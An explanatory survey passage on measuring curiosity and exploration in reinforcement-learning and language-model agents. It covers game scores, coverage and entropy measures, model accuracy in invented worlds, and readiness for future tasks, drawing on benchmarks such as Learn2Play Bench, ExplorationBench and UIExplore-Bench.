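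However, good design doesn't guarantee that curiosity will succeed. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that curiosity can replace the score entirely in simple environments such as Atari but cannot clear richer games alone. The paper instead uses curiosity to search for short stretches of play that end in something very unfamiliar, on the theory that these often reveal how the game works.

If the explanation is right, it gives no reason to expect curiosity and usefulness to agree in an environment that nobody designed. Distractions and danger are both reasons to expect them to diverge. The noisy TV problem did not appear in the games that Burda and colleagues studied, as one would expect if designers leave out distractions that lead nowhere, but a robot outdoors is surrounded by such distractions, from ripples on a pond to passing traffic. An Atari agent driven by curiosity avoids death because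 dying returns it to a familiar first screen. A robot that falls down the stairs has no such reset, and the fall may be more surprising than anything else it experiences, so curiosity could reward it for falling.

Simulations support the general point that the best kind of exploration depends on the environment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared several intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds. Randomness and fatal danger changed how well each one worked, and none was best everywhere.

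Curiosity can work outside games, since animals successfully explore environments that nobody designed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them intrinsic preferences of some kind. But evolution fitted animals' curiosity to their environments, and game designers build games to suit the curiosity players already have. An engineer who takes a prediction-error reward that did well on Atari and puts it in a household robot has matched neither the reward to the house nor the house to the reward. The robot may still explore usefully, but the Atari scores are weak evidence that it will.

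Burda and colleagues offer their explanation tentatively, and their experiments do not test it. A direct test would keep the same agents and vary the games, for example by moving the new scenery to places where the player earns no points. If curiosity and score agree because of how designers build games, the curious agents' scores should then fall towards those of random play.

### Montezuma's Revenge

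If a score depends so much on how a game is built, success in one game may not carry over to others. Exploration research on Montezuma's Revenge is a clear case. The player has to cross many rooms full of traps and rarely earns any points. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) called it perhaps the hardest available Atari game, and took its success there as strong evidence that a bonus for unfamiliar images was useful. Other researchers then competed on the same game. The best scores rose from 6,600 points to 14,000 and then to 400,000, but the agents used different learning algorithms and had very different amounts of practice.

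Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed these differences by giving every agent the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames of play. They changed only the exploration method. Unlike the agents in the 2018 study, theirs received the game's points as well as a curiosity bonus.

The baseline was *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes the action it thinks best except for an occasional random one (by the end, one action in a hundred). The researchers compared it with four bonuses:

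- CTS and PixelCNN are two statistical models for estimating pseudo-counts, and both reward unfamiliar images.
- RND rewards the agent's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which tends to be large for images unlike those it has seen.
- ICM rewards prediction error on inverse-dynamics features.

They also included NoisyNets, which uses no bonus and explores by adding noise to the agent's own network. Following the usual practice, they adjusted the settings of each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran the agents on all 60 games. These are average final scores for six of them:

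| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
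| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored more than six times as much as ε-greedy. Across all 60 games, its final score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25, equal in one and lower in 34, though often by little. ε-greedy beat all four bonuses on Gravitar, Venture and Solaris, which researchers had also classed as hard to explore. Taïga and colleagues found that methods that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the wider set. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy by a clear margin overall.

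Two obvious explanations for the bonuses' poor results did not hold up. The first was that tuning the bonuses on one game had made them worse on others. When the researchers retuned CTS and RND on five other games, both improved on those five but did no better than before on other easy games. The second was that the agents needed more training. When the researchers extended training to a billion frames, most scores on the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge improved.

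The bonuses may have improved exploration even where they didn't raise scores. In a game with frequent rewards, an agent can find the points without exploring much, so better exploration adds little and the bonus may be a distraction. The effect of a bonus on score also depends on the learning algorithm, and a bonus that helps a weak learner can be useless to a strong one. Researchers had called Gravitar and the others "hard" because an older algorithm with ε-greedy exploration couldn't score well on them, but Rainbow can. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make a bonus redundant by replaying rare, important events many times from memory.

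### Language models in unfamiliar games

By 2026, researchers were also using games to test agents built on large language models. Such a model may have been trained on text about Breakout or Montezuma's Revenge, so it could score well on a famous game without discovering anything. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch earns the player a promotion, and hard work doesn't help. The agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, and receives a score at the end of each episode. It plays ten episodes of each of the five hardest games and five episodes of each of the others. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can improve only by using what it remembers. In half the games, the characters or layout change between episodes but the rules stay the same.

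The researchers divide each score by a reference score for that game, usually the best possible, and multiply by 100. They then report four numbers. *Max* is the highest score in a run of episodes, averaged over three independent runs. *Mean* is the average over all episodes. *Learning gain* compares the end of a run with its beginning. If y is the average score in episode t and there are T episodes,

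$$\text{LG} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad k = \min\left(3, \lfloor T/2 \rfloor\right)$$

*Learning slope* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode. For example, an agent that scores 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60 has a Max of 60, a Mean of 48, a gain of 30 and a slope of 10.

| Player | Max | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
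| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses, the software that passes a model's actions to the game and manages its record of past play. Among the eleven models tested in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average scores, while Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest learning gain. Qwen's gain was only 2.2 points larger than Opus 5.5's, and each model's gain varied by about four points from run to run, so their order could easily change. Changing Opus 5's harness made a larger difference, raising its gain by almost six points.

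The improvement scores seem to measure learning from experience. Li and colleagues found that Opus 5's learning gain was −5.1 in a simpler set-up that erased everything between episodes, but +11.4 when they kept the full record of earlier episodes. Both runs used the same model, so its fixed abilities can't explain the difference.

But improvement is an imperfect measure of exploration. An agent that works out the rules during its first episode and then scores 60 every time has a gain of 0, the same as an agent that never learns anything. An agent can also know more than its score reflects. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 worked out which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but it assigned the rooms one at a time without planning ahead, which left the last guest without a safe room.

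Records of play are better evidence of curiosity than scores are. In GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. After one failed combination, an Opus 5 agent decided never to combine gems of that grade again and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791. The researchers could see from the score that the agent fell short, but they had to read the log to find that it had stopped experimenting. They also compared agents running Opus 5 with the top three of the 21 to 30 people who played each game. The agents' sequences of actions were more alike from one episode to the next (0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.54 for the people). After a drop in score, people reached a new personal best in the next episode 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. Li and colleagues caution that varied actions are not necessarily good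 exploration. The comparison is also limited because the people were chosen for their high scores.

Learn2Play Bench gives every agent a goal and a score, so it can show whether an agent discovers and uses unfamiliar rules when it has a score to raise, but not whether it would look for those rules without one. An agent that experiments only to win and one that also wants to know how the game works could get identical results.

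*ARC-AGI-3* gives the agent less information. Its prompt tells the agent to win, but the agent has to discover what counts as winning. When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had reached 62.7 per cent by September. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9 per cent in a different harness. Memory accounts for some of these differences. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model's score tripled when the harness kept its past reasoning and condensed long histories. The way the games are presented also affects scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the games in text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the official test, cleared every level. The imitations weren't exact,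 and the five originals came from the easier public set, but some of the original difficulty was probably in reading the grids.

The scoring rule also works against curiosity. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If h is 20, an agent that finishes in 20 actions scores 100 per cent. If it spends another 20 actions finding out what the other objects in the level do, it scores 25 per cent, although it knows more about the level.

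## Judging curiosity by coverage and by accuracy of knowledge

To credit an agent for what it finds out, whether or not this helps it win, researchers can measure its exploration directly instead of using the game's score. They can count how much of the environment the agent has visited (its coverage) or compare its beliefs about the environment with the truth. Both methods work even where nothing counts as winning.

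### Three measures

Let |S| be the number of states in an environment, N(s) the number of times the agent has visited state s, and p(s) the share of its time spent there.

*Discovery* is the share of states that the agent has visited at least once. The symbol **1**[...] stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

$$D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}[N(s) > 0]$$

*Evenness* describes how equally the agent has divided its time. Researchers measure it either by the entropy of the visits, which is highest when every state gets an equal share, or by the distance of the visits from equal shares, which is then 0:

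$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log_2 p(s) \qquad\qquad U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\left(p(s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\right)^2}$$

*Model error* compares the agent's estimate P̂ of the probability that action a leads from s to s′ with the true probability P. The average runs over all combinations of state, action and next state:

$$E = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_{s,a,s'}\left(\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right)^2}$$

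Suppose an agent spends 70 of 100 steps in one of four states and 10 in each of the others. Its discovery is 100 per cent, but its entropy is only 1.36 of a possible 2 bits, and its distance from equal shares is 0.26.

Gruaz and colleagues justify evenness by the time between visits to each state. An agent with a fixed policy takes 1/p(s) steps on average to return to state s. The agent in the example returns to its most-visited state every 1.4 steps on average and to each of the others every 10, which averages 7.9 over the four states. Equal visits would lower this average to 4, the minimum possible.

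The distance U doesn't follow this reasoning exactly. An agent that divides its time equally among 99 of 100 states and never visits the last has a distance of 0.001. An agent that visits half the states twice as often as the other half has a worse distance, 0.0033, even though it returns to every state within 150 steps on average. A researcher who cares about unattended states should therefore also report return times or discovery.

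To calculate model error, the experimenter has to know the true probabilities. The simulated agents of Gruaz and colleagues estimate them by counting. If C(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is how often this led to s′, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s') + 1/|S|}{C(s,a) + 1}$$

With 100 states, the agent gives every outcome of an untried action a probability of 1 per cent. If the action always leads to the same place, one trial raises the estimate for that place to 50.5 per cent, and nine trials raise it to 90.1 per cent. The first trial halves the error and each later trial reduces it by less, so an agent lowers its model error fastest by trying many actions once each.

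An agent can spread its visits evenly across states and still learn nothing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a three-state environment in which only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises the entropy of visits skips that action, moves to a random state and stays there. The entropy is averaged over many runs, so the random move spreads out the visits even though the agent then stays in one state. Afterwards, the agent can guess the fact no better than a coin toss.

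### Rooms or images

Discovery and evenness also depend on what counts as a state. Suppose an environment has four rooms. Three are bare, each with its own unchanging appearance, and the fourth has a screen that shows 12 different images equally often. A researcher can count the states as four rooms or as 15 images, one for each bare room and 12 for the screen.

| Agent | Entropy by room | Entropy by image | Rooms seen | Images seen |
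|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides its time equally among the rooms | 2 bits | 2.9 bits | 4 of 4 | 15 of 15 |
| Only watches the screen | 0 bits | 3.6 bits | 1 of 4 | 12 of 15 |
| Looks into each room once | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 of 4 | 4 of 15 |

When entropy is measured over rooms, the agent that divides its time equally has the highest possible entropy and the screen-watcher has the lowest. The screen-watcher has the higher entropy if we measure over images instead. Rankings by discovery can also reverse, because the agent that looks into each room once has seen more rooms than the screen-watcher but far fewer images.

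The reason is easy to calculate. If q is the share of its time that the agent spends in the room with the screen,

$$H_{\text{image}} = H_{\text{room}} + q \log_2 12$$

An agent can therefore gain as much as 3.6 bits by watching the screen, more than the 2 bits it can gain by visiting all four rooms equally. An agent that maximised its entropy by image would spend 80 per cent of its time at the screen, and its entropy by room would be only about 1 bit. This is a mild form of the noisy TV problem, but here the television distorts the researcher's measure as well as the agent's reward.

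The opposite mistake is possible when different places look alike. If two of the rooms were identical, an agent that went back and forth between them would have an entropy of 0 by image, the same as an agent that never moved. In general, with O for observations and S for true states,

$$H(O) = H(S) + H(O \mid S) - H(S \mid O)$$

The second term is the variety of images within a state, and the third is the uncertainty about the state that remains after seeing an image. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli, 2024) derives bounds on how well the entropy of observations approximates the entropy of true states. The bounds depend only on how states produce observations, so a designer who knows that relationship can correct for it. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) proposes that the agent instead estimate which state it is in and spread out those estimates. Both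 approaches assume that someone has already defined the true states.

That decision depends on what the images contain. The description by room seems right if they are random patterns, but if they are 12 pages of a repair manual, an agent that ignores them has missed most of what there is to learn.

Viteri and colleagues offer a criterion that can separate these cases without counting states. One policy explores at least as well as another if, whichever possible world is real, someone with the first policy's records could reproduce what the second would have observed, using random numbers where necessary. Watching the screen adds nothing for anyone who knows that it shows random patterns, because they can produce a typical sequence with a 12-sided die, but they can't produce the unknown text of a manual that way.

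In their own example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day. An agent can either find out at the start whether the alarm will ever ring, after which a display goes dark, or keep the display on and watch random digits and colours. Anyone with records from the inspection could imitate the display, but no one could tell from records of the display whether a silent alarm will ring later. The agent that inspects the alarm has therefore explored strictly better, although it has seen less variety. But the criterion is hard to apply because it requires a list of the possible worlds, and Viteri and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate such a score in every case.

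### Six rewards in five kinds of world

The most systematic comparison of intrinsic rewards on all three measures is the simulation by Gruaz and colleagues. Their agents always know exactly which state they are in, so the choice between rooms and images does not arise. Four of the six rewards were novelty, surprise (the −log p reward from the noisy TV test), information gain and empowerment. The remaining two were less familiar:

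- The *maximum occupancy principle* (MOP) adds to surprise a reward for varying one's actions, −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent chose the action.
- *Successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration* (SPIE) rewards a move into a state that is easy to reach from the current one but hard to reach from anywhere else, such as the far side of a bottleneck.

The researchers also ran an agent that acted at random. They generated 50 of their 100-state worlds in each of five classes.

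| Class | Special feature | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Novelty, surprise and information gain led to similar discovery |
| Sink | 50 extra one-way connections into one room | Novelty gave the best discovery, and differences in evenness grew |
| Source | 50 extra one-way connections out of one room | Surprise and information gain gave better models than novelty |
| Stochastic | Actions in one room have random results | Surprise and MOP agents stayed in that room and visited states unevenly |
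| Mixed | One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain had an advantage in model accuracy |

Novelty was the best reward for evenness. Information gain was generally best for the other two measures, and surprise also did well on them. The source room shows why no single reward was best on every measure. An agent has to keep returning to this room to learn where its many exits lead, but a novelty-seeking agent avoids places it has already visited often.

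To check that these results didn't depend on a few designs, Gruaz and colleagues created 135 variants. They gave each of the five classes three degrees of branching, three numbers of rooms and three room sizes, and generated 100 worlds for every combination. On average, the same rewards as before performed best on each measure.

Branching had a large effect of its own. In a further experiment, 96 states formed either a straight line or a tree, and the other four formed a sink. Novelty and SPIE were among the best rewards on the line, but on the tree they were among the worst for discovery and model accuracy. A novelty-seeking agent sometimes takes a known route to a rarely visited state instead of trying a new action, so it can miss whole branches. Adding connections to the sink, by contrast, generally favoured novelty and SPIE.

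The same caution applies to studies of people. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* reports that novelty-seeking best predicted most participants' choices, followed by information gain. Gruaz and colleagues point out that an earlier result in favour of novelty came from an environment much like their straight-line one, and suggest repeating that experiment in a branching environment.

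Empowerment did badly on every measure. The researchers call their version "naive" because the agent calculated empowerment from its own estimates instead of the true probabilities. An agent that has tried no actions in a state expects each action to lead to every state with equal probability. The mutual information between action and outcome is then zero, so the agent estimates that it has no control there. It therefore stays where it has already been, usually in the sink if there is one. When the researchers gave the agent the true probabilities, it spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options. The result is evidence against using empowerment to explore unknown places, but not against using it when the agent already knows its surroundings.

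No reward won on all three measures, so Gruaz and colleagues combined the two that had done best:

$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{information gain} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{novelty}$$

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the combined agent was almost always about as good as the best single-reward agent, whatever the measure and class. Even a small amount of novelty brought evenness close to the best level. This helps a designer who can't decide among the three measures or doesn't know what kind of world the agent will face.

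The researchers tuned how randomly each agent acted, separately for every combination of reward, measure and class, which came to 90 settings in the main comparison. This tuning makes the comparison between rewards fairer, but an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to manage without it.

### What a table of states leaves out

Researchers call worlds like these *tabular* because the agent can keep a table with an entry for every state. Gruaz and colleagues also gave their agents perfect memory and efficient planning. This made it easier to attribute a poor result to the reward rather than to a weak learner, but they acknowledge that limits on either ability could change which reward is best.

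An agent with a camera has no table of states, so it must work out which images show the same state. *From Curiosity to Competence* compares a tabular agent with one that learns to represent states from images, using a world model called DreamerV3. Both explored a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. The tabular agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it kept trying to predict its slides on the ice and often ended up in the lava. The one that sought empowerment never left its starting state and never died. Adding the two rewards produced more discoveries per death.

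When learning from images, the agent that sought empowerment now explored all of its first room, though it still didn't get past the exit, and adding the rewards helped less. The experiment also shows a flaw in all three measures, which ignore any harm done while exploring. A robot that fell down the stairs ten times while mapping a building perfectly would get the same score as one that mapped it equally well without falling.

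The differences between rewards can also change in richer environments. Keller and colleagues found that many rewards for visiting rare states or gaining control beat random exploration for simulated robots that sensed their own joints. The same rewards brought no benefit in Craftax, a survival game that the agents saw as images. They measured how well the agents later performed tasks, because they thought coverage alone doesn't specify what an agent should learn.

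### Coverage of software

Agents built on language models often have to use unfamiliar software, where it is natural to ask how many of the available functions they have found. Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, present UIExplore-Bench, in which an agent explores GitLab, a website for storing and managing computer code. If F_t is the set of functions the agent sees at step t, its score after T steps is the number of different functions seen so far, which the researchers then express as a percentage of the human average:

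$$\text{UFO}@T = \left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{T} F_t\right| \qquad\qquad \text{hUFO}@T = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{UFO}@T}{\text{UFO}_{\text{human}}}$$

UFO stands for "UI-functionalities observed". The site comes in three versions: "abundant", which is full of projects; "moderate", which has users but no projects; and "sparse", which has neither. In structured mode the agent reads the page's underlying code, and in screen mode it sees only a picture. These are the percentages after 2,000 actions:

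| Mode and agent | Abundant | Moderate | Sparse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured: random | 44.1 | 17.4 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Structured: breadth-first search | 89.5 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 41.9 |
| Structured: UIExplore-AlGo | 80.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| Screen: random | 37.6 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Screen: GUI-Bee | 69.9 | 25.8 | 5.3 | 33.7 |
| Screen: UIExplore-AlGo | 59.3 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

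Breadth-first search follows the links on each page before going deeper. GUI-Bee, an earlier exploration method, received the exact positions of everything it could click in this comparison. UIExplore-AlGo, the researchers' own agent, used two language models from 2024, one to propose unfamiliar multi-step actions and another to carry them out. On the full site, breadth-first search beat UIExplore-AlGo. On the empty site, most functions appear only after the agent has registered a user and created a project, and the simpler methods almost never got that far.

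Failing to create a project could ruin a run. In a test with three random seeds, one run of UIExplore-AlGo never created one and did no better than the simple methods. Its rule for seeking novelty had steered it away from retrying an action it had left unfinished. Most of the published scores come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

The human average is also a rough benchmark. It comes from three people who each explored the abundant site for an hour and found between 2,196 and 2,722 functions in structured mode. The researchers used the same average for the other two versions, so a score of 76.4 on the empty site compares the agent with people who explored the abundant one.

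Nica and colleagues also had to decide what counts as one function, a practical version of the problem of the four rooms. They count links to two different projects as the same function, but may count two "Home" buttons that look different as two. They wrote rules by hand for the difficult cases. They rejected an existing measure that counts distinct page structures because changing the colour theme alters the code near the top of every page, so an agent could double its coverage by switching themes and revisiting all the same pages.

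A function counts as soon as the agent sees it, or in structured mode as soon as it appears in the page's code, even if it is hidden from view. But an agent can see something without using it. In tests described in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions to a task in the agent's environment, then measured separately how often agents found them and how often they acted on them. Even under the best conditions, in most runs agents ignored the solutions they had found.

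Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, make coverage more selective by using a checklist of the objects, places and possible actions that a competent explorer should find in each environment. The agent's score is the share of the checklist it discovers. With up to 100 steps and no task, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent on average across three simulated worlds, GPT-4.1 found 49.3 per cent, and three small open models found between 22 and 31 per cent. Training two of the small models to complete tasks made them worse explorers, with one falling from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent.

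Ye and colleagues tested whether the discoveries were useful by giving each explorer's notes to the same small model and having it attempt tasks. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, notes from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2, and notes from the small explorers lowered it slightly. High coverage of this checklist therefore went with useful knowledge, but limited exploration sometimes produced notes that were worse than having none.

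### Accuracy in worlds with invented rules

To measure what an agent has learned, a researcher needs to know the truth and be sure that the agent didn't already know it. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) meets both conditions by using two invented worlds with unfamiliar rules. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 rules to discover, and AlienLogic is a system of logical proof with 24. Each comes with a manual that is partly wrong. In AlienCode, for example, the command to print 100 prints 127, and a command that supposedly counts positions from zero counts from one.

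The agent sees the manual and some worked examples, then explores for four rounds. In each round it can make up to 12 calls to a tool that runs its programs or checks its proofs. The researchers record the experiments it chooses, which they call probes. Before the first round and after each of the four, they make a copy of the agent without tools, ask it which rules it believes, and give it 70 new tasks. It answers each task three times. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its accuracy after round t is

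$$M_t = \frac{100}{70}\sum_{j=1}^{70}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} y_{j,k,t}$$

This design separates three abilities that a single score would combine: choosing good experiments, stating what they reveal, and using that knowledge. Each system explored each world three times. The table gives each system's final accuracy as a percentage and the number of rules it stated correctly at the end of its best AlienCode run.

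| System | AlienCode: best run | AlienCode: mean | AlienCode: worst run | Rules stated (of 31) | AlienLogic: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 49.0 | 27 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1 | 79.5 | 73.8 | 28 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0 | 39.7 | 6.2 | 28 | 59.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0 | 38.7 | 5.7 | 28 | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 69.0 | 53.2 | 37.1 | 27 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 23 | 77.6 |
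| Hy4 preview | 63.3 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 26 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.5 | 46.3 | 23.3 | 25 | 73.8 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 40.0 | 24.8 | 4.8 | 26 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 22 | 75.2 |

The systems learned from exploring. No AlienCode run scored above 15.7 per cent before exploring, and systems that had the same number of turns to think, but no feedback from the world, finished between 0.5 and 11 per cent. In AlienLogic the systems started higher, because many of the ordinary rules of logic still held.

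The choice of probes mattered in AlienCode. When Zhang and colleagues made each system repeat the probes from its own best run instead of choosing new ones, the median score fell from 67.4 to 41.2 per cent. With a fixed set of probes that ignored the system's hypotheses, it fell to 5.7 per cent. The repeated runs gave each system the same evidence as its best run, so the loss seems to come from no longer deciding what to test next. But because the comparison starts from each system's best run, and three repeats with one system's probes scored 47.1, 10.0 and 46.7 per cent, chance could explain part of the gap. In AlienLogic, choosing the probes made almost no difference.

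Systems sometimes stated the rules correctly but failed to use them. When a system had correctly stated every rule that an AlienCode task required, it still solved the task only 73.4 per cent of the time. Judged by its number of correct rules, Kimi K3 improved over the last two rounds of one run, from 14 to 22, but its accuracy on the tasks fell from 15.2 to 5.7 per cent. It had lost track of how numbers work inside a function, and 69 of the 70 tasks depended on that rule.

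A few AlienCode rules mattered far more than the others. Two rules about counting positions were involved in 51 of the 70 tasks. In the first round of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a short program that exposed both, and its accuracy rose from 11.0 to 81.9 per cent.

The results also varied greatly by chance. Two runs of the same system could finish 73.3 points apart, although repeated answers to the same tasks hardly varied. Ranking systems by their best run favours systems that occasionally do very well. In AlienCode, for example, Kimi K3 ties for third by its best run but comes seventh by its average. Zhang and colleagues also caution that, unlike these small, fully predictable worlds, real scientific exploration involves noisy observations, expensive experiments and much longer periods of work.

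### Perfect knowledge of trivia

Critics can object that all these measures would give high scores for learning things that don't matter. In the earlier example, a room has 1,000 random digits on the wall and two levers, one of which opens the door. An agent that reads the wall and ignores the levers knows 99.9 per cent of the room's 1,001 facts, while one that finds the right lever and ignores the wall knows 0.1 per cent. Accuracy of knowledge therefore has the same weakness as total information gain, even though the researcher checks the agent's beliefs against the truth.

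An agent with a complete model would know about the lever too, so trivia alone can earn a perfect score only in a world that contains nothing else, where the agent could hardly have done better. But real environments contain far more than any agent can learn, so a designer will almost always be comparing incomplete models, and it matters which parts are missing.

The criterion of Viteri and colleagues doesn't settle which knowledge matters more either. They describe an environment in which the agent can read only one of two unknown bits. Whichever it reads, it can't reproduce the other from its records, so neither choice counts as better exploration. This is true even if one bit indicates which lever opens the door and the other is a digit on the wall. To get a single score, Viteri and colleagues have to give each possible experiment a weight, and the weights determine which knowledge takes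 priority.

Benchmark designers also assign such weights, though less openly. Nica and colleagues do so by counting a thousand project links as one function, and Ye and colleagues by writing a checklist. In *ExplorationBench*, a rule's weight is set by how many of the 70 tasks require it. These choices keep most trivia out of the score, but they depend on the designers' judgement of which truths matter.

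The best evidence that plain coverage is useful comes from another simulation by Gruaz and colleagues, who tested whether their three measures predict success at finding rewards. In the first version, a reward was present from the start and the agent had to discover it. In the other two, the reward appeared after 2,000 steps. The researchers told the agent where the reward was in the second version, so it needed an accurate model to get there quickly. They didn't announce the reward in the third, which favoured agents that kept visiting every state. Information gain was best in the first two versions and novelty in the third, matching the earlier results for discovery, model accuracy and evenness. Combining information gain and novelty was close to the best in all three.

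However, the researchers placed each reward at random, with every state equally likely. Under that assumption no state is trivial, and an agent that has discovered 84 of 100 states has found 84 per cent of the places where a reward could be. If 90 per cent of rewards instead appeared in a single room of 16 states, an agent that had discovered only that room would have a discovery score of 16 per cent but be ready for 90 per cent of rewards. An agent that had discovered everything except that room would score 84 per cent but be ready for only 10 per cent of rewards.

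## Judging curiosity by readiness for tasks not yet set

Suppose a robot explores a building all day, and in the evening someone gives it a job. How well it does the job is a natural measure of how well it explored. On this view, exploration succeeds if it leaves the agent able to do whatever people ask of it next. Finding the lever that opens the door counts for more than reading the digits on the wall if people are more likely to want the door open than to want to know a digit. Coverage doesn't reflect that difference, and a game score measures performance on only one task.

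To turn this view into a grade, let J_k be the agent's rate of success at task k after exploring, and p(k) the probability that someone will set that task. A researcher can report the average or the worst case:

$$J_{\text{average}} = \sum_k p(k)\,J_k \qquad\qquad J_{\text{worst}} = \min_k J_k$$

The probabilities p(k) make up the task distribution.

### Two robots and four rooms

Suppose every job is to fetch something from one of four rooms. Robot A spent the day looking round all of them and now succeeds 60 per cent of the time in each. Robot B spent most of the day in the workshop, where it now succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of the time in each of the other three.

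| Task distribution | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Every room equally likely | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Workshop 0.7, other rooms 0.1 each | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Worst room only | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A is the better explorer in the first and last rows and B is better in the middle one, although neither robot has changed. If q is the probability of a job in the workshop, B's average is 0.3 + 0.65q, which exceeds A's when q is above 0.46. A repair firm and a delivery firm could therefore agree on what each robot had learned and still disagree about which had explored better.

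### Letting evolution choose the reward

Animals are in much the same position as the robots. A newborn can't know where it will find food, so it needs motives that will serve it in many possible surroundings. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built their optimal reward framework on this idea. They start from a measure of evolutionary success and a range of environments, then look for the reward that makes a learning agent most successful on average. In the notation that Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, use for the same framework, the best reward is

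$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and its limitations, and R_A is the set of reward functions it could have. E is an environment drawn at random from the chosen distribution. The history h is everything that happens when A spends its life in E learning from the reward r_A, and F(h) is the fitness of that life, such as the number of meals eaten.

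The agent sees only r_A. F corresponds to the evening's job, and the distribution of environments to the odds on the four rooms.

The simplest candidate is a reward for fitness itself. Because R_A, the set of candidate rewards, includes it, the best reward in the set can never do worse than the fitness reward, and it can do better because real agents have limits. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding can do better if it also values intermediate steps such as eating.

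In their first experiment, the agent lived in a grid of 36 cells, divided by walls into four areas, with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened one, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent could eat the food during that step before it escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Every meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. The boxes' positions varied between lives but stayed fixed within each one, so the agent had to learn a route to them in each life.

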